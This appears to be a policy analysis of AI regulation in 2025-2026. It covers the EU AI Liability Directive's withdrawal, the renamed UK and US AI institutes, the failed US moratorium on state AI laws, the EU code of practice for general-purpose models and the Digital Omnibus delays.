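The European Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue when an AI system harmed them. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that this caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement. National governments had made little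 progress on it, and in January 2025 the member drafting an opinion for Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary.

Axel Voss, who had argued for binding duties in 2023 and was leading Parliament's work on the directive, blamed industry lobbying. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the Financial Times that the EU was reducing its rules to become more competitive, not because of American pressure. Her explanation partly supports his. The proposal had long been stuck, and a Commission that had promised to cut red tape had little wish to rescue it. The decision came before the summit, but the competitiveness argument probably contributed to it.

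The withdrawal also mattered less for frontier developers than it seemed, because the EU had already adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. That directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose manufacturer can be liable for defects even if it was not careless. Governments had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Claimants did lose help with cases outside its scope, such as discrimination by a recruitment system.

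### The renamed institutes

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day.

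No public evidence shows that ministers had planned the new name long in advance, and in January an official plan for AI still recommended that the government support and expand the "AI Safety Institute". But ministers are unlikely to have designed a new remit and a team on criminal misuse, and negotiated with Anthropic, in three days. The new name also matched the government's complaint about the Paris statement. The institute's chair said that it had focused on security from the start, and the institute continued to test frontier models, so the change affected its language and peripheral work more than its core work.

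The American institute changed later and more sharply. Its director left in the week before the summit, and the American delegation to Paris did not include its staff. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told it to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to assess Chinese and other foreign models. The center kept voluntary agreements with developers and continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

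No announcement before the summit mentioned the US AI Safety Institute's new name. The change of direction had begun in January, when Trump ordered a review of the policies that had created the institute. Vance spoke to a large audience in Paris about a decision his government had already made.

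## The attempt to suspend state AI laws, March to July 2025

After President Trump rescinded the reporting requirements Biden had imposed on frontier AI developers, any binding US rules for them would have to come from the states. In the spring of 2025, companies, think tanks and Republicans in Congress called for a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. It passed the House of Representatives in May and failed in the Senate in July.

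### The "learning period"

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, proposed the moratorium in May 2024, eight days after California's Senate passed SB 1047. In the institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, he wrote that the race with China was intensifying and that more than 700 federal and state proposals threatened to overwhelm American developers with red tape. He argued that a pause would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow and legislators time to learn which problems needed rules.

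Thierer's pause would have limited new federal rules as well as state ones. It would have ruled out AI licences, a general AI regulator and open-ended liability for algorithms. He accepted that states should keep some authority over education, insurance and law enforcement, and that existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply to AI.

He took two earlier moratoriums as models. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access and from singling out online commerce for extra taxes. A 2004 law limited federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight. Congress extended both moratoriums. It first set the tax moratorium at three years, renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Congress meant the spaceflight limit to last eight years, but it now runs until 2028.

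Neither precedent closely matches frontier AI. Barring states from taxing internet access cost them revenue but did not leave their residents less protected from harm. The spaceflight law restricted only safety rules for people on board, who had to consent to the risk. Regulators could still protect people on the ground, who are more like the people a dangerous model might injure.

### What OpenAI asked for

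In early 2025 the White House invited comments on the AI action plan that Trump had ordered in January. Just Security found that federal preemption was one of the main themes of the submissions. OpenAI (2025) put it first among its proposals of 13 March. It suggested a partnership in which companies would share information about their models and risks with the federal government. In return, they would be protected from liability and from state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

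This request was narrower than the moratorium Congress later debated, but it directly targeted frontier safety rules. It also marked a change in OpenAI's position. In 2024 the company had opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought the federal government should handle frontier safety, but the federal scheme it now proposed was "purely voluntary". A developer could therefore have avoided compulsory state duties by joining a federal programme that imposed no compulsory duties.

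OpenAI tied the request to China through what it called "regulatory arbitrage". It argued that state laws burden only American companies because they are harder to enforce against Chinese ones. Italy's experience with its January order against DeepSeek gives this argument some support. But a federal safety law would have the same weakness, as would any duty that a foreign company can evade. OpenAI did not estimate what state rules would cost, and no state yet had a frontier safety law that could give a Chinese rival an advantage.

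Meta told the White House in April that state rules would raise compliance costs, according to Claims Journal (2025). The same month, Thierer (2025) took his proposal for a moratorium to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* said a moratorium should "at a minimum" restrict state efforts to regulate the power or capabilities of frontier models. It quoted the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, who had said America must win "the battle against China" and would not be competitive if it regulated like Europe or California. Guthrie also feared that the industry would move elsewhere. His committee published its moratorium less than six weeks later.

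### The Senate hearing of 8 May

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the same case at a hearing with four technology executives. According to the committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and that Europe had fallen behind because of heavy regulation. As evidence, he said that European companies receive 6% of global funding for AI start-ups. Draghi gave the same figure in his report but did not blame regulation alone.

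Cruz told the witnesses that SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created a "California DMV" for AI models, referring to the state office that licenses drivers. But the Legislature had passed the bill before Newsom vetoed it, and the bill did not require a licence for AI models.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. Altman said it would be "quite bad". He found it hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules, and he wanted a single, light federal framework. Michael Intrator, head of the data-centre company CoreWeave, worried about building in a state whose rules might later keep him from fully using his investment. No witness disagreed with Altman when Lummis asked whether any did.

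At the end, Cruz asked the executives whether they would support a "10-year learning period" for states or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but one light-touch federal approach sounded great to him. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD wanted "thoughtful regulation" at the federal level, and Intrator agreed with both of them. Brad Smith of Microsoft was the most favourable, though he expected the federal government to lead on product safety and pre-release reviews. The executives wanted federal rules instead of state ones, which is different from having neither for ten years.

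State law was also a low priority for them. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Tim Sheehy had asked each of them to say, in five words or less, what they needed from the government to win the race. Smith asked for more electricians and broader AI education, Intrator for an easier way to build large projects, Su for policies that would help companies move faster, and Altman for the supply chain and "sensible policy". Smith later said that the race with China would depend most on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and Altman said nothing else would help if the country got its infrastructure wrong.

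### Did 1,000 bills make a patchwork?

The bill count cited for the patchwork claim grew and changed meaning as people repeated it. OpenAI counted 781 "AI-related" state bills in mid-March. Thierer's letter of 3 April put the number introduced by the end of March at more than 900, compared with 743 in all of 2024. By May, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer wrote of over 1,000 measures "now pending". A client note from the law firm Goodwin, *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), said the moratorium would override more than 1,000 pending state bills, while the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* described about 1,000 as enacted or pending. In July, Tene (2025) called them "regulatory bills" in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the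 Vine*.

"AI-related" is a much wider category than "regulatory". It includes bills that set up study groups, set rules for how state agencies use AI, or punish people who make sexual deepfakes. A proposal introduced in both chambers can also count twice. Many legislatures had finished their sessions by May, so some of the bills that people called pending could no longer pass.

Far fewer became law. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks such bills, reported in July that 38 states had adopted or enacted around 100 AI measures that year. That suggests roughly one in ten bills passed, though the trackers use different definitions. The new laws included one in North Dakota against using an AI-powered robot to stalk someone and one in Arkansas on who owns AI-generated content. The count also includes Montana's "Right to Compute" law, which makes it harder for the government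 to restrict computing.

When the Senate voted, no state had a law in force that set safety duties specifically for frontier developers, so the patchwork of such laws was still a prediction. Thierer had a strong interest in finding examples, and besides SB 1047 he named bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Of the bills in those three states, only New York's RAISE Act had passed a legislature, on 12 June, and the governor had not yet signed it. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, and required them to have safety plans and report serious incidents. In California, Wiener's SB 53 still dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

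The complaint was stronger for companies that build AI into products for hiring, lending or insurance. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required risk assessments for such uses, due to take effect in February 2026. Thierer pointed out that similar bills elsewhere defined terms like "consequential decisions" and "deployers" differently, and that many also differed in how they defined AI. A company selling recruitment software nationwide would have had to reconcile them. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, warned of this problem when he signed the law and asked Congress for a national approach. Manufacturers and retailers, who mostly use AI rather than develop it, also backed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

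A moratorium limited to these laws on uses of AI would have addressed most of the documented complaint without affecting frontier rules. OpenAI had asked for nearly the opposite, and Thierer wanted, at a minimum, a halt to frontier rules.

The patchwork claim also conflicts with another claim its supporters made. Thierer told a House subcommittee in May that excessive state and local mandates had a "Sacramento Effect", by analogy with the influence of EU rules outside Europe. But if companies across the country follow California's rules, they have one standard in practice. Other Americans can fairly object that they did not elect the people who wrote it, but that is an objection to California's influence rather than to a patchwork.

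### The House text

Guthrie's committee released its moratorium late on Sunday 11 May, in Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium was part of a plan to modernise the Commerce Department's computer systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. Thierer praised the provision but said he had not written any of it.

The original text, quoted in Hung (2026), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws and kept existing ones, but they could not have enforced them. Goodwin listed California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah as states whose existing laws the text would have affected.

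Before the vote, the House narrowed the ban to systems that had "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. A committee spokesperson said the exemption would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

Under the House text, a state could not have fined a developer for failing to test a frontier model, but the exemption might have let it keep the testing requirement by making the failure a crime. That would have given California's lawmakers a reason to bring back something like the perjury clause they had cut from SB 1047.

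The House provision was ceiling preemption, a cap on what states could regulate, but it set no federal standard. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported it, replied that states could still use consumer protection laws that did not single out AI. That is true, but such laws mostly let a state act after a company has deceived or injured someone, while a frontier rule is meant to make the developer test a model before release. The House had also dropped two features of Thierer's first proposal, a limit on new federal rules and a general exemption for fields such as insurance and education.

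The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, so a single member switching from yes to no would have defeated it. Most of the debate was about taxes. RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it.

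### Why the Senate used broadband money

The House text was unlikely to survive the Senate's budget rules. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans had 53, so they were using reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a budget bill. The Center for American Progress explained that the Byrd rule bars a provision from a reconciliation bill if it has no effect on the budget or if its budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy purpose. A ban on enforcing state laws does not, by itself, change federal spending or revenue. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who supported overriding state laws, told Fortune (2025) that he was unsure the ban could get through.

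Cruz responded on 5 June with text that made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), the text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which gives states grants to extend internet service. To be eligible, a state would have to pause its AI regulations. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this approach. By late June the text used the term "temporary pause" for the moratorium, which would still last ten years.

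Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said that the condition applied only to the new $500 million and that states could decline it. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking Democrat on his committee, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text covered all of the programme's $42.45 billion. States had received their allocations but had not yet committed the money to the companies that would lay the cables, and the text blocked those commitments until a state certified that it would comply. The administration could also withdraw a state's grant and reissue it with the new condition attached.

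Her example was Utah, a Republican state whose law requires businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. Utah could have lost access to $317 million even if it wanted none of the new money. Axios (2025) reported that Doug Calidas of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation read the text the same way. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Cruz and Cantwell were still arguing about it on 30 June.

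Cruz's assurances that states had a choice weakened the competitiveness argument for his provision, because a condition that states can refuse does not create a national market. If he was right, California could have given up its share of $500 million and kept all its AI laws. Companies would then still have faced a patchwork, with AI rules in some states and none in others. The sum was large enough to make most states comply only if Cantwell's reading was correct.

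### Objections from both parties

Opposition to the suspension was unusually broad. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, it included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed it.

Many Republicans objected on behalf of the states. Cochrane, in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, argued that the House provision would undermine federalism without replacing state guardrails with federal ones. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was defending her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against unauthorised AI imitations of their voices. The country music industry is a large employer in Nashville. "Until we pass something that is federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium,"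 she said at a hearing on deepfakes in May.

Democrats talked more about the technology companies. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said people expected Congress to rein in the companies' abuses, "not to give them blanket immunity". At a House hearing the day before the vote, members repeatedly raised the case of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after using a chatbot from Character.AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told them that similar products were spreading and that the solution was prevention.

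Supporters and opponents of the moratorium both had to deal with the lack of a federal law on frontier models. The Take It Down Act, which Congress had just passed, dealt with a different problem. It makes internet platforms remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Obernolte thought the states had helped to block a national privacy law because they had grown attached to their own, and he wanted to prevent the same thing from happening with AI. But a ten-year moratorium would also have removed the companies' main reason to accept a federal law, which was to escape state rules.

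Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. Von der Leyen had said much the same in Paris. This is a good argument for national rules, but the EU had first passed EU-wide rules in the AI Act.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* notes that state laws such as Colorado's have given policymakers early models for regulating new technologies. Nobody would have learned much about how those laws work during a ten-year "learning period" in which no state could enforce them.

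### The Cruz-Blackburn compromise

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz to shorten the pause from ten years to five. The deal would exempt state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. A law would be exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

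That last condition caused most of the trouble. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote the same evening that the text seemed not to protect the laws its drafters meant to exempt and would probably lead to a lot of litigation. EPIC (2025) made a similar objection the next day. A law that requires chatbots to check a user's age burdens chatbots by design, so a company could ask a court to decide whether the burden was undue. The R Street Institute answered in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the new wording only named some of the general laws the pause had never been meant to cover. It may have been right about the intention, but companies had asked for a moratorium partly to escape legal uncertainty, and this test would have created more of it.

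The compromise did not protect frontier safety rules. Its exemptions covered the subjects that Blackburn and other critics had raised, and catastrophic risk was not among them. A law written only for the largest AI models was also very unlikely to qualify for an exemption as a general law.

| | House text, May | Senate text, June | Cruz-Blackburn text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Ten years | Five years |
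| States affected | All | Those that took the broadband money | Those that took the broadband money |
| Effect on a frontier law such as New York's RAISE Act | No enforcement until 2035, except of criminal provisions | No enforcement until 2035 if the state took the money | No enforcement until 2030 if the state took the money |

The deal lasted about a day. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn thanked Cruz for trying to find acceptable language but withdrew her support. She then joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Republican Susan Collins of Maine in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether.

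### The 99 to 1 vote

The Senate struck the moratorium from the bill early on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, and Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

The margin reflected how the Senate works more than what senators believed. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so four Republicans were enough to remove the moratorium, and Blackburn, Collins and Josh Hawley of Missouri had already come out against it. Once the provision was clearly going to fail, its remaining supporters had little to gain from voting to keep it, since opponents could describe that as a vote against protecting children. Republican leaders also had almost no votes to spare on the bill as a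 whole, so they had good reason to drop anything that might lose them one.

Several of the 99 senators who voted to strike the suspension had publicly made the competitiveness argument. Moreno had told reporters in May that "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states", and Lummis had prompted Altman to warn about such a patchwork at the hearing. Blackburn objected to suspending state laws before Congress had replaced them, which did not rule out preemption later.

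Cantwell, who led the opposition, shared Cruz's goal of winning the AI race but disagreed with him about whether state consumer laws would slow the United States down. She told the executives in May that she was "all for winning" against China, and argued that federal technical standards and investment in research would help the country move faster. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said that removing the moratorium would let Congress work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers".

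The vote showed that the competitiveness argument was not enough to pass a ten-year suspension of state laws with no federal rules to replace them, at least once the suspension threatened laws that Republican states valued. Frontier safety had very little to do with the result. Guthrie said afterwards that he would keep working on the idea and hoped for "state preemption in the end".

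## The EU code of practice and the calls for delay, 2025 to 2026

While the US Congress debated state laws, the EU was approaching 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would begin to apply. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but it doesn't specify the tests or how much risk is too much. The voluntary code of practice would supply those details. The Act's added cost for a frontier developer depended largely on this code, so companies lobbied hard over its wording.

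### How experts drafted the code

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They included Yoshua Bengio; Rishi Bommasani, whose Stanford team had scored leading models against Parliament's draft of the Act; and Markus Anderljung, who led the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the code's safety and security chapter, and other experts wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright.

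Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in the drafting process. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and collected comments on each. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applied its safety measures only to providers of models with systemic risk, while its copyright measures covered every provider. The Act had set a deadline of early May 2025 for the finished code, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

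### What the safety chapter requires

The safety chapter takes a provider through the following steps:

1. Write a safety and security framework, which describes how the company will assess and limit severe risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. The AI Office must receive a copy.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.
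3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, studying past incidents and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent outsiders must normally test the model too.
4. Compare the results with limits that the provider set in its framework, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is too high, the provider must reduce it or hold the model back.
5. Put safeguards in place, such as filtering training data or monitoring use, and protect the model's weights against theft.
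6. Send the AI Office a report by the time of release that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim one.
7. Keep monitoring the model after release and report serious incidents. The time limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

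Providers set their own risk limits and need no approval before a release, which keeps delays down. A provider could still lose time to outside testing, especially if it brings testers in late.

Much of this work was also familiar to large developers, several of which had published safety frameworks before the Paris summit, as they had promised in Seoul. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged at that summit that the code largely matched what its members considered best practice. The new burdens for these companies were therefore mainly outside testing, reporting to a regulator and the risk of a fine if they did poorly what they had previously done voluntarily.

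### Did industry weaken the code?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected to the third draft of the code on competitiveness grounds. In *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, it argued that the draft went beyond the Act and would put companies that signed at a disadvantage to those that didn't. It wanted the final text to support the EU's plans to cut red tape.

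The final code gave CCIA little of what it wanted on safety:

| CCIA's objection to the third draft | Final code |
|---|---|
| Compulsory outside assessments, which legislators had rejected when they negotiated the Act | Outside testing remains, with exemptions if the model is similar to one already found safe or the provider searched in time and found nobody qualified |
| Requirements during development, for models that might never reach the market | Requirements remain, but lighter tests are enough until release approaches |
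| "Harmful manipulation" too vague to assess in a model | Remains one of the four compulsory risks |
| Easier terms for models derived from safe ones, which CCIA welcomed in principle but found unclear | Easier terms remain, with revised definitions |

Campaigners nevertheless accused the industry of weakening the code. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl wrote that large technology companies had "heavily" influenced it. EU officials rejected the accusation, according to Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper. Caroli and Uuk agreed that earlier versions had been stronger. Caroli had helped negotiate the Act as an adviser in Parliament, and Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting. They pointed out that developers had attended workshops closed to everyone else.

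The campaigners' best example is discrimination. Early drafts required providers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the third draft moved it to a list of optional risks. The move fits the industry's general demand for a narrower code. The final text partly reversed it by requiring providers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

The experts also cut the number of safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10, but they did so partly by merging several of them. For instance, they moved protection for employees who report problems from its own commitment into the one on responsibility within the company. Industry probably influenced the code's scope and level of detail, but the code kept the duties that industry had described as most damaging to competitiveness.

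### The letters of summer 2025

The US government also opposed the code. In April 2025, two months after Vance's speech in Paris, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft. Caroli and Uuk attribute the code's late publication partly to growing criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. In August Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws he thought discriminated against American technology companies. He named digital taxes and the rules on digital services and markets, but not the AI Act.

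European companies had meanwhile begun asking for more time. On 30 June, 33 start-up founders and investors complained that companies could not comply with rules that did not "yet exist in workable form". Three days later, 46 chief executives asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Their letter covered the duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices. They said a pause would give companies time to implement the rules and the EU time to simplify them.

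The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Philips. These companies mostly use AI or build it into products, so the high-risk rules affected them more directly. The exception was Mistral, an AI developer with a direct interest in pausing both sets of rules. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed less than four months after calling the Act workable.

The Commission refused the next day, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there would be no pause and no grace period. Caroli and Uuk supported the refusal on 10 July. They argued that the legal duties were in the Act, which companies had been able to read for a year, and that the code offered one way to meet them. They also said that only a handful of companies would face the strictest duties, and that a delay would penalise those that had already prepared.

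They were right about the small number of companies, but "ready" was an overstatement. The code appeared a few hours after their article. On 18 July the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the duties covered. On 24 July it published the template for summarising training data, which left developers nine days to complete it. CCIA had warned in the spring that companies could not judge the code properly without these two documents.

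The guidelines also defined who counts as a provider. Under them, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This kept nearly every European business that adapts an existing model from counting as a provider, and it removed much of the uncertainty that had troubled start-ups under SB 1047.

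The shortage of time also mattered less than the letters implied, because fines could not begin until August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that companies signing the code might need time to carry out all its measures, such as those on cybersecurity. In practice, providers had a year to comply without risking a fine, although the Commission had refused to call it a grace period.

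### Who signed the code

By the beginning of August, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and all the companies just named. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Not signing gives Chinese companies no legal advantage, since the Act covers their models in the EU either way.

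Google signed the code with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals or requirements to reveal trade secrets could harm Europe's competitiveness. Mistral signed within days of asking for the two-year pause. A company can want the rules delayed and still sign the code as the easiest way to comply once they apply.

Meta was the only large American developer to refuse the code entirely. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. Meta published its models' weights, so it had more reason than most developers to worry about duties that continue after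 release, but Kaplan did not name any particular safety test as the problem in his statement. Meta remained subject to the Act's duties despite refusing the code.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said it supported AI safety, but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Its choice counts against the claim that safety rules are what make Europe uncompetitive, because xAI accepted the chapter written for frontier models and rejected the two that also apply to ordinary developers.

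CCIA had predicted that a demanding code would leave signatories worse off than other companies. The Commission tried to prevent this by offering signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Companies that didn't sign had to demonstrate compliance in their own way and could expect more questions. Nearly every large Western developer signed, which suggests that they found the code's demands bearable. Signing doesn't show that they thought the underlying duties were worth having, because those duties applied whether or not they signed.

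### What Draghi wanted paused

On 16 September 2025, a year after his report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi told a conference in Brussels that the AI Act was "a source of uncertainty". Kroet and Genovese's *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* quotes him as asking the EU to pause the Act's next stage, on high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, until it better understood the drawbacks. This proposal was narrower than the headlines, which described him as wanting to pause the Act.

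Draghi did not ask for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models. He said that the codes of practice, which most major developers had signed, and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities". The chief executives had asked for a pause in both sets of rules, so the EU's best-known advocate of competitiveness disagreed with them on frontier models. He also said more generally that regulators should judge models by their real abilities and demonstrated risks. This would be a reason to revise the compute threshold, which the Commission has since put under review.

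Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post published after the speech, went much further. It argued that the Act and the GDPR together made Europe likely to miss the benefits of AI, and dismissed the guidance on general-purpose models as hundreds of non-binding pages that added ambiguity. Its main example was an American entrepreneur who would not sell his tutoring software in Europe. The Act treats such software as high-risk because it assesses students and directs their learning. The example is therefore evidence about the rules Draghi wanted to pause, but it has little bearing on frontier safety.

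### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission made cutting red tape a priority in February 2025 and proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI that November. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) links the proposal to that priority and to Draghi's report. Competitiveness was therefore an official reason for reopening the AI Act only 15 months after it entered into force.

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards and other help were available, with a final deadline in either case. Parliament and the national governments rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered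 into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties had been due to begin.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine their providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
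| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The regulation kept the duties for general-purpose models. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but leaves Articles 53 and 55 unchanged. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general legal validity through a separate implementing act, but providers can still rely on a code that it has assessed as adequate. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also lists the duties for general-purpose models among those already in force.

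The Omnibus even strengthened the supervision of frontier developers. The AI Office gained exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with powers to inspect premises and impose periodic penalties. The change also made supervision simpler, because a company that sells a chatbot based on its own model now deals with one regulator instead of up to 27.

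*Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business* (Newman, 2026) described the agreement as a chance for companies to shed what many saw as excessive burdens. That is accurate for companies that use AI in recruitment or build it into machines, but developers of frontier models gained much less.

### Why the general-purpose duties stayed

The official reason for postponing the high-risk rules is that the support companies needed was late. European standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards, technical specifications that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. Many governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Parliament and the Council wrote in the regulation that these delays risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". Providers of general-purpose models, by contrast, had a code of practice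 and a single enforcer, the AI Office.

This explanation fits most of the facts, but it is incomplete. Providers of general-purpose models had no harmonised standards either. According to the regulation, codes of practice have "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a presumption of compliance. The code was an adequate substitute mainly because the companies that needed it had helped to shape it and had large legal departments. If missing standards had been the only concern, lawmakers could have kept the Commission's plan to start the duties once the standards were ready. They preferred dates that companies could plan around, even if the standards arrive sooner or later than expected.

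Timing is a simpler explanation for why the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose models. When it proposed the Omnibus, the general-purpose duties had applied for more than three months and most large developers had signed the code. Suspending those duties would have meant lifting rules that companies were already following, which would have benefited the companies that had done the least to comply. The high-risk duties had not started, so the only disadvantage of postponing them for companies already complying was that they had spent money early.

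The political reason for leaving the strictest duties for general-purpose models alone was probably that they fall on a few developers, nearly all of them foreign. High-risk rules affect hospitals, banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state, and their trade associations can press 27 governments for relief. No recital gives this reason, but the regulation contains several concessions to small and medium-sized companies, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking about how widely the burden was spread.

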